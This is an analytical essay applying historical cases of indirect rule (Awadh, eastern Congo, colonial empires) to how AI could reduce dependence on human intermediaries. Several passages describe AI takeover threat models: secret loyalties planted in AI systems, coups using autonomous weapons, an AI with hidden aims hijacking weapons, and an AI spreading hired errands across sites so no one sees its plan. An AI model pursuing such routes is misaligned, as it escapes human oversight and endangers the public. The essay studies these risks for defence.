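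In an established democracy today, anyone planning a coup has to win over soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and who expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons could make those soldiers' cooperation unnecessary. The whole army would not need to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After the coup, AI workers could keep the economy and the government running during strikes and civil disobedience. The new ruler could then replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

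Forethought describes three ways a small group might get into this position. Leaders could openly demand AI systems that put their orders first, perhaps during a war or another emergency. A company's executives could give AI systems secret loyalties that survive safety tests and pass from one generation to the next. Or a few people could get exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. In all three cases, people are the dominant party, at least at first.

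Broman's condition helps show why this change would be so large. In the earlier example, people with a 25% chance of successful resistance would comply with a policy that left them up to 40 worse off. If AI soldiers and workers cut that chance to 5%, they would comply with one that left them up to 200 worse off. The ruler could impose losses five times as large without having to buy anyone's support. Intermediaries would lose their bargaining power even though people were at least as angry as before. This is closer to what happened in Mexico than in Egypt, because resistance would become too weak to protect the bargain.

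The argument depends on strong assumptions. Forethought considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in the relevant fields and can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Armies and governments would also have to deploy these systems widely, and the people being replaced could oppose that. Soldiers who know robots could make them powerless have a reason to insist on keeping human units, much as encomienda holders fought the New Laws. But they may accept the robots anyway if they think a rival country is about to automate its army.

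One remedy Forethought proposes is to give AI systems some of the human ability to refuse. Developers would train them to follow the law and reject orders that could help someone stage a coup. Governments would buy military systems from several suppliers and make sure no single person could direct enough of them to seize power. Their refusal would be most useful in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires and a leader can use AI to prepare a plausible legal case.

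But a military system that sometimes refuses its commander's orders has some power of its own. It could use that power to stop a coup that human soldiers would once have stopped, but also to defy a legitimate government if its judgement is bad or it has hidden aims. People may understandably hesitate to let it refuse orders. Continuing to require some humans' cooperation avoids part of this problem, but only if those humans are willing to refuse when necessary.

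## What happens when the human intermediaries perform badly?

An intermediary can fail the dominant party without meaning to resist it. An empire's tax collector may be unable to do the job, may be able but unwilling and pocket the money, or may have done the job well until his bargain with the empire eroded his ability. The taxes go missing in every case, but the remedies differ. The empire can train or replace a collector who lacks the ability, and reward or threaten one who is unwilling. If the bargain itself is ruining collectors, a replacement will probably fail too.

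### Wearing out through use

The local governments strained by foreign trade are examples of this last failure. Gallagher and Robinson wrote that they tended to "wear out and even collapse with use", and thought this explained many of the changes from indirect to direct control.

In Egypt, debt and foreign supervision had weakened the khedive's government before Britain sent an army to restore it. The army crushed so much of the Egyptian state that only British force could make what remained work.

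Local governments did not always weaken under indirect rule, though. Many African states kept their own rulers under Britain, and in a summary of *Continuity or Change?*, Müller-Crepon describes follow-up work arguing that indirect rule strengthened some local governments. Where Britain ruled through existing centralised institutions, areas with better soil for cash crops gained more primary schooling, apparently because local governments taxed the crops and spent the money on services. The link between soil and schooling was weaker where Britain ruled more directly. So an intermediary that keeps its own revenue and has to answer to local people may improve with use.

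### Awadh, 1801 to 1856

Britain took away much of both from the rulers of Awadh, a large kingdom in northern India. In 1801, the ruler, Saadat Ali Khan, signed a treaty with the East India Company. William Sleeman described its terms in *A Journey Through the Kingdom of Oude, in 1849-1850*, written while he was the British Resident, or envoy, at the Awadh court. The Company promised to defend the ruler against foreign and domestic enemies and to supply troops against rebellions at no further charge. In return, he gave up about half his territory and agreed to dismiss most of his army, which shrank from 80,000 men under his brother to 30,000. He also promised to govern for the good of his subjects, through his own officers, and to follow British advice.

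These terms left the rulers responsible for governing well but made it harder for them to do so. *Talukdars*, landed magnates with their own militias, held much of the countryside, and a ruler with a smaller army could do less to control them. British protection probably also made the rulers less careful, since they could call in British troops against a revolt and so had less need of their subjects' goodwill.

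The British even chose the king. When Nasir-ud-Din Haidar died in 1837, the Resident followed instructions he had kept secret and put the dead king's uncle on the throne. He also had the uncle sign a promise of absolute submission. The British government in India cancelled the promise because it felt that demanding one was undignified when the country was already so much under British control.

The court caused some of the misgovernment. By Sleeman's account, Nasir-ud-Din inherited a treasury of 100 million rupees and left 7 million ten years later, while his chief minister's family took about 1.5 million a year. The ministers expected Britain to take over the kingdom and thought the British would never find enough proof to make them return what they had stolen. Officials who expect to lose their posts have a reason to take what they can first, so the prospect of a takeover may have made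 the government worse.

British officials repeatedly warned the kings that Britain would step in if they did not govern better. Sleeman concluded that fifty years of experience had proved they could not. He proposed that Britain run the administration and give the surplus revenue to the royal family. In February 1856, the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, went further by deposing the last king, Wajid Ali Shah, and annexing the kingdom, giving its misgovernment as the reason.

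British officials had complained of misgovernment in Awadh for decades, so misgovernment cannot explain why Britain annexed the kingdom in 1856. Dalhousie had already annexed the Punjab and several other states, and had called Awadh "a cherry that will drop into our mouth one day". Britain also had reason to expect the land to be profitable. The districts it took from Awadh in 1801 yielded about 13 million rupees a year at the time and about 21 million by the late 1840s. If misgovernment had been the only problem, Britain could have adopted Sleeman's plan, which would have dealt with it without taking the kingdom's surplus.

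An anonymous 1856 book called the official case a "fiction of official penmanship" and claimed that the people of Awadh preferred their own princes. The website Book Excerptise attributes it to a man named Bird, who had left British service for the king's. Neither he nor Sleeman, who had toured the kingdom on Dalhousie's orders, was neutral.

Events soon gave Bird's claim some support. *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58* (Mukherjee, 1980) describes how the new administrators, who had too little time and experience to investigate, assumed that landholding worked as it did in the neighbouring British provinces. They nearly halved the talukdars' holdings and taxed many areas far too heavily. Talukdars and peasants depended on each other, and when Indian soldiers in the British army mutinied in 1857, both groups joined the revolt. Organised resistance lasted until the end of 1858. Britain then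 returned most of the talukdars' estates and governed the countryside with their help.

The misgovernment therefore seems to have been real, but Britain had helped to cause it and used it as a pretext once it wanted the territory. Britain also badly overestimated how well it could govern the territory itself.

### Armed groups and chiefs in eastern Congo

Intermediaries can also lose their positions while doing their job well. The best evidence comes from *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of 106 villages in North Kivu, a province where hundreds of armed groups have operated since the 1990s. The researchers used villagers' memories to reconstruct 249 periods in which one of 41 groups controlled a village for at least a month. They recorded who collected taxes, settled disputes and recruited fighters, and collected information on 306 village chiefs.

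The armed groups still relied on chiefs. In the first year of control, the chief organised collection of the main household tax in 68% of cases, although the group itself settled disputes in 77%. In a quarter of cases, the chief held public meetings to persuade villagers that the group deserved to rule. Foreign-backed groups, which tended to lack legitimacy, got this help in 35% of cases.

Groups delegated more to powerful chiefs. The researchers measured a chief's power by combining more than twenty characteristics, from management skill to villagers' belief that he could control the rain. They found much the same pattern when they estimated power from simpler facts, such as whether the chief was related to his predecessor. Groups also delegated more to chiefs of the villagers' ethnicity and less to chiefs of the group's own ethnicity. This suggests that groups used chiefs because the chiefs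 had a standing with villagers that the groups lacked.

The longer a group stayed, the more directly it ruled. It took over settling disputes and added road tolls and taxes on mills and markets, while the chief kept collecting the household tax. The chief campaigned for the group much less often, and the group did not campaign more itself, presumably because it no longer needed to. The researchers compared later years of each period of control with earlier years of the same period, so fixed differences between villages or groups cannot explain this trend.

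One paper concludes that indirect rule lasts only until rulers acquire enough skill to replace local elites. A chief may side with the villagers, for example by hiding how much they could pay, so rulers would rather govern without him once they can.

The trend is better established than this explanation. The study did not measure what the groups learned, and villagers might instead have become used to the groups or more afraid of them. The periods of control lasted about four years on average, so the evidence for later years comes only from groups that stayed that long, which may have been unusually capable. Still, if this explanation is right, a chief who serves a group well makes it stop needing him sooner.

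### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

A profession that loses its skills is the closest AI counterpart to a government that wears out. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

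The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

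But this was not a randomised experiment, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before they had it, though chance could explain that gap. If the new patients had fewer growths, or the doctors were more rushed, both rates could have fallen without any loss of skill.

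*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's change from before to after was larger than chance could explain.

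Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the loss might fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss, because its less experienced doctors gained about two years of practice during the study, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

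A benefits agency that used AI every day would be more like the Polish centres, because its caseworkers would never have a period without AI in which to recover. It might also hire people who had never assessed a claim alone. Neither study tested people with so little experience, since even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before their study began.

### Does human review improve AI decisions?

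Caseworkers who lose some skill may still be worth keeping if they improve on what the AI system does. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine, which varies a lot between tasks. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44%. The trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

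The results were worse for open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 doctors and six written cases, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger, so doctors may now add even less on cases like these. However, the doctors used the model as an adviser, whereas a caseworker would usually check a finished draft.

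People often miss an AI system's mistakes. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system would have, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in hospitals. In another experiment, doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors.

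Case-by-case review can also miss a system that performs badly overall. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

Sánchez suggests that people work best with AI when its answers are easy to check. A radiologist can check a spot the system has marked by looking at it, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This idea is untested but plausible. If it holds for disability claims, caseworkers would be good at noticing that the system had missed a letter, but much worse at noticing that it had misjudged whether someone's pain stops them working.

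### Which failures would lead to direct control?

Bad performance gives the dominant party a reason to take over only if that party suffers from it. Caseworkers who approve every draft without reading it fail the claimants, but they suit a supplier that wants its system's decisions to go through, or a system with aims of its own, so neither would have a reason to replace them.

A minister who has to answer for wrong decisions, however, could train caseworkers who cannot judge the drafts, or hire better ones. But results like GPT-4's would make it tempting to leave caseworkers out. If the caseworkers can judge the drafts but don't bother, the minister could insert deliberate errors to see who catches them, which would reveal some of the effort that the formal model treats as hidden.

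Poor performance is most likely to produce a misleading case for direct control when the arrangement itself has eroded the intermediaries' skills. Suppose an agency stops training caseworkers and gives those who remain hundreds of drafts a day to check. A review then finds that they catch almost no errors, and the supplier proposes to remove them. The finding would be accurate, as many of the complaints about Awadh probably were, but it would be little evidence of what caseworkers could do under better conditions. The Awadh case is also a reason to compare the proposed remedy with the complaint. If the complaint is that caseworkers are slow, taking away their power to overrule the system goes well beyond what is needed to address it.

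### Learning from the people it works through

Caseworkers who do their job well may also give the system's maker the data it needs to replace them. This is an inference from the Congo study, which did not involve AI.

Suppose the system drafts a refusal, and a caseworker changes it to an award and writes down why. The record contains the claim, the system's mistake, the right answer and an explanation. The supplier can train the system's next version on thousands of such records, and those from the most skilled caseworkers would improve it the most. That version will probably make fewer of the mistakes that caseworkers used to catch, so they will overrule it less often and checking will look unnecessary.

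A village chief could withhold some of what he knew, which is harder for a caseworker whose software records every change. But the agency's contract could bar the supplier from training on agency records, and a system with aims of its own might learn little from corrections unless its maker used them in training. Caseworkers who approve drafts unread would give the system nothing useful to learn from, and their approvals might even reinforce its mistakes. Bad reviewers could therefore delay their own replacement and make the system that replaces them worse.

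### Why a poor intermediary may stay

A dominant party may keep intermediaries who do the job badly. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Congo's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, wanted direct rule and issued decrees to abolish the authority of customary chiefs. He had far more power than any of the armed groups that came later, but widespread resistance forced him to abandon the reforms.

Intermediaries may know things they have never written down. The British had plenty of experience taxing land elsewhere, but in Awadh they did not understand what talukdars and peasants did for each other. A caseworker may know that a certain claimant always says he is fine, or that a local doctor's letters leave out the worst. Her corrections to a draft record what she decided, but not always how she knew. Sánchez proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that doctors can draw out social circumstances and preferences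 missing from an AI system's data. The protection this knowledge gives would weaken if AI systems interviewed claimants themselves.

The law can also keep human intermediaries in their roles, because holding one licensed doctor responsible is easier than dividing the blame among an AI system's developer, the hospital that bought it and the staff who used it. According to Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A supplier that fears such claims has good reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, even a mediocre one. But regulators may accept AI decisions on narrow tasks. In a US trial with 900 people, a system that detects diabetic eye disease met the regulator's targets without a specialist checking its results.

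An official who stays for these reasons may have little power. An agency could keep caseworkers for decades to take the blame for decisions they could no longer make themselves. Britain left kings it considered incompetent on the throne of Awadh for half a century. When it asked the last of them to sign away his government, he refused, and Britain annexed the kingdom anyway.

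## How cheap has direct action become for AI systems?

By one count, Europeans and their descendants overseas controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick complained that other historians had studied why Europeans wanted colonies but taken for granted that they could get them. *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to a later book, restates his explanation of how they got them. Steamboats took guns up rivers that sailing ships could not enter, quinine protected Europeans from malaria, and modern firearms made conquest "cheap, easy, and rapid".

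The main objection is that empires also grew without some of these tools. Cohen's *Malaria and French Imperialism* finds that the French used surprisingly little quinine even into the twentieth century, and that malaria kept killing their soldiers at a high rate. France still expanded steadily because it recruited Africans in the territories it had conquered and sent them to conquer others. Recruitment reduced the European death toll of conquest, which medicine had not done, because fewer Europeans had to fight.

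Headrick also sees limits to what technology can do. He thinks Britain conquered India more through tactics and organisation than through better weapons. After the Second World War, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all lost ground wars to insurgents despite controlling the air.

Empires used steamboats and rifles to coerce people, but still relied on local chiefs to govern them. So it matters which of an AI system's abilities are becoming easier to use, as well as how easy they are.

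### Software and networks

AI systems can act directly most easily where the work happens entirely on computers. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability similarly, by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. Newer models have since exceeded that trend.

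In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test from the end of the year. The simulated network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a weakness for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

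The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had taken 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute tested them without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public versions. A setup error also gave them more initial access than the institute intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. It had automated defences but no security team, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice, keep its access or do lasting damage. The institute still regards the results as a minimum, since a model that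 passes a test may be capable of more.

Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest tier. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and would probably do better.

An intruder that broke into a benefits agency's computer systems could threaten to stop payments, which is coercion, or secretly change who gets paid, which would be direct control of those decisions until an auditor noticed. To keep that control for years, the intruder would have to answer claimants' letters, pass audits and keep its access through every repair to the system. A successful break-in is weak evidence that a model could do this administrative work.

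The $168 figure also excludes the consequences of getting caught, which may be minor for a criminal gang that is hard to trace but could be much more serious for an AI system that its maker can retrain.

AI agents can do many ordinary office tasks too, but people have been slow to let them. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The AI Agents Can't Find Anyone to Help Yet* that Uber's drivers made 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that AI agents had ordered about 500 of them. United Airlines announced in November that it would ban agents from making bookings for customers, partly because passengers have to declare that their bags contain no explosives, and having an agent declare this for them might break federal rules.

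The passenger supplies authority, as a chief did, because ticking the box takes no skill. But rules about who can sign a form are much easier to change than a village's idea of who its chief is.

### Robots and driverless cars

Physical work is harder and more expensive for AI systems, though it is getting cheaper fast. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked.

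At a 96% success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day would fail on 40 of them. It could still save a car maker a good deal of labour, but the plant would need people to deal with the failures.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten kinds of task, with five practice attempts at each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. It succeeded in every scored attempt at playing a toy piano and at fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts across all the models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

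Tests on real robots have produced similar results. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a two-armed robot and succeeded in 41% of attempts at 16 tasks, up from 20% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

In a test with real robots described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. It took about 30 minutes and $115 in model usage for each task it completed. Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter.

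As a rough comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the simulated network cost about $11 an hour, while the robot tasks cost about $230 an hour, not counting the price of the robot. Playground's faster projection of $12 for three minutes still works out to $240 an hour, because all the improvement comes from failing less often. Model prices could also fall, but for now hiring a person to load a dishwasher costs much less than having a model do it with a robot.

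AI has taken over driving on a larger scale than any other physical job. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week in American cities, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). The company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But on 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

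Waymo has replaced the driver but still needs the regulator's consent, so it can act directly only in one job and only where it has permission. Its safety record suggests that doing the job well doesn't guarantee permission to do it, since the state acted on a few alarming incidents even though the record was good on average.

Some robots also rely on human operators. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) describes Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that rents out remote operators to take over when a robot gets stuck. A company that bought a robot to avoid depending on its warehouse staff could then depend on operators in another country instead.

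### Weapons and who commands them

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They are the most obvious means of coercion, but armies own them, and officers decide when and where to use them. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and plans to have it operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo reported by DefenseScoop (December 2026). *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments agreed in Geneva to begin developing international rules after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft them, and the governments left open whether the rules will be binding.

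The companies that supply the AI have tried to keep some say in its use. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional.

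In terms of collaborator theory, the government is the dominant party in this dispute and Anthropic is an intermediary trying to set terms. The government holds that a military supplier should not be able to refuse. If it prevails, command of these weapons will depend on the consent of fewer people, and those who lose their say will include some of the people who understand the systems best.

An AI system with aims of its own would have to persuade the officers or hijack the weapons. The network tests make hijacking slightly less far-fetched than it was a year ago, although the simulated company did not monitor its network as real armies do. Controlling the weapons would also not be enough to let the system do a caseworker's job.

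### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent that cannot do a physical job may be able to pay a stranger to do it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people, send them instructions and pay them for errands such as collecting a package or inspecting a shopfront. It lists more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments in escrow until the job is done.

Actual use seems far smaller than these numbers suggest. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder reports 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user a month. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 parcel pickup that drew 30 applicants but still went undone. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*,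 found in October that the site's figures still fell well short of its publicity.

People post many of the jobs too, as Heise's *Rent a human* points out. The best measurement is in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which examined 303 job listings and found that 99, about a third, had come through channels meant for software. If AI agents used only those channels, they posted at most 99 of the listings, and perhaps fewer, because a person can also write a simple script to post through them. The study also found six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud and impersonation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, warns against generalising from these results until others have repeated them on more sites and over a longer time.

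These hired workers are intermediaries, but they have almost none of the bargaining power that made chiefs and princes worth courting. If one applicant refuses to collect a parcel, there are 29 others. The workers have no local standing or special knowledge, and they may not know what the job is for. According to the survey, a safety filter would have to consider combinations of steps that each look harmless. A worker who sees only one of those steps has the same problem, and so has little chance of refusing to take part in the plan.

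For simple errands, a large pool of strangers is close to a direct means of action, because replacing any one of them costs almost nothing and any one of them could refuse without changing the result.

Hiring someone costs more when the job needs a skill or a particular location. A technician who can repair a substation and lives near it could ask for far more than $40. The hiring agent also has to check that the work was done properly, without being able to see it. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examines how much proof RentAHuman's listings require from workers. A worker can easily prove that they collected a parcel, but it may take another technician to confirm that a repair is sound.

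The website is probably the strongest intermediary in this arrangement, because it holds the money, sees every job an agent posts and could ban the agent. An AI system that relied on one such site would be making one large bargain instead of many small ones, like a firm that relies on a single cloud supplier. The system might respond by spreading its jobs over several sites, which would also make it harder for anyone to see the whole plan.

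### Self-sufficient AI

At the far end of the scale, AI systems would need no help from people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls this *self-sufficient AI*. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

To keep running without people, an AI system would need robots to maintain the power supply, the data centres and one another. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and build new power plants. If people had been doing all the maintenance at power plants until then, even a system capable of that work might fail before it built the robots it needed.

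Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She chose this milestone partly because an AI system that wasn't self-sufficient couldn't kill everyone without destroying itself.

Direct control requires much less than self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks, and an empire that relied on local farmers for its food could still govern them. Self-sufficiency matters to the bargain because, without it, the people who keep the machines running could in principle stop doing so.

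In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to full automation of a sector such as farming or AI research. She defines them by what would happen if the people, or the AI systems, disappeared. The table applies them, with invented numbers, to a benefits agency that decides 1,000 claims a day when people and AI work together.

| Stage | What defines it | AI alone | People alone |
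|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Without people, the work stops | 0 | 300 |
| *Adequacy* | Without people, some work still gets done | 50 | 300 |
| *Parity* | Losing the AI would do more harm than losing the people | 400 | 300 |
| *Supremacy* | Removing the people would increase output | 1,100 | 300 |

Farming has not reached even the first threshold. Tractors and harvesters have made farmers much more productive, but the machines would stand idle if no human could work on a farm. Chess is well past the last threshold, because a human partner now only slows a computer down.

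A dominant party could gain from a takeover before the AI reaches supremacy, since it may prefer worse work that it controls completely. In the earlier example, the intermediary's work was worth 100 a year and the switching cost was 50, so direct control had to yield more than 75 a year to justify the switch. If the AI cost nothing to run and value rose in proportion to the number of claims, the AI would have to decide more than 750 claims a day on its own, which is well past parity but short of supremacy. Cotra once used what happens to be the same level to define full automation of AI research, as a slowdown of less than 25% after a company fired all its technical staff.

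An AI system that is merely adequate could still matter in an emergency. An agency whose staff went on strike could keep urgent payments going with a system that decided only 50 claims a day, and a ruler facing a revolt might accept a month of terrible government.

Cotra thinks AI research will cross these thresholds before AI production, which she defines as everything from chip plants to the power stations that run the finished systems. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years and would not be very surprised if it already had, since no company would hand its research over to AI as soon as AI could barely do it. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more. She argues that the resulting systems could learn physical skills from much less data, and that production would then depend mainly on making enough robots.

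### How long will AI need people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra again forecasts that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about whether robots are limited mainly by their hardware or their software. Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots can handle objects nearly as well as people. The human hand is full of touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it requires the right amount of force. Cotra suspects that the software is the bigger problem. If so, the robots that factories already make could become useful as soon as better models control them.

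The results from late 2026 favour Cotra on this point. XDOF's success rate doubled in two months because a new model was controlling the arms, whose hands had presumably not improved. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five tries. Better control can evidently get a lot more out of ordinary hardware. There were still failures with the laundry and the dishwasher, and it is hard to tell whether the hands or the models caused them.

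Lee's argument about repair has held up better. A human body can work for decades in many conditions, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. His example is Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The robots worked well and the company has grown, but they are still not everywhere, perhaps because keeping them running takes too much human labour for the profit they bring. He thinks getting from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

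The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra uses, and double their output every year. After ten years, they would have made about 10 million. If each robot lasted a year, about 5 million would be working. If each lasted a week, about 100,000 would be. None of the robot tests above measured how long the machine would last, so the rapid gains in skill are little evidence against Lee on this point.

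*Tacit knowledge*, which people have but have never written down, is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could also work it out by reading and experimenting, though it would do so badly at first.

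Companies are already trying to record such knowledge in other trades. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that an AI lab is offering free plumbing, heating and electrical repairs so that it can film the workers with wearable sensors and train robots on the video. It is unclear what the workers get, beyond their pay, for helping to train robots that could replace them. Video would miss some of what a plumber knows by touch, so this may work less well than recording a caseworker's corrections.

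The disagreement that bears most directly on bargaining is over how many people AI would need if it had good robots and could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest, and the same is true of telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces all over the world. He does think this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

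Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map the whole chain of dependence and track the number as it shrinks. A dominant party could coerce a few thousand people or find that many volunteers, but it could not easily do either with tens of millions scattered across rival countries, so the danger rises well before the number reaches zero.

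Lee's point about geography seems right for the next several years, because even a clever robot is useless in the wrong place. I am less confident in his 50-year forecast, which relies on the slow progress of delivery robots and driverless cars. The models that now lead the robot tests improved more in three months than their predecessors had in a year. Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which far more intelligent systems design tiny machines that copy themselves. Neither Lee nor Cotra has much evidence about this route.

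### Offices before mines

The cost of direct control is therefore likely to fall at very different times in different places. A benefits agency mostly processes documents and issues payments, so an AI system could do most of its work for little more than the cost of running the model. Caseworkers would then be protected only by the law, claimants' trust and whatever they know that is not in the files. Tax offices and insurers are in much the same position. Chip plants and mines also need people to repair broken machines, so the cost will probably fall later there.

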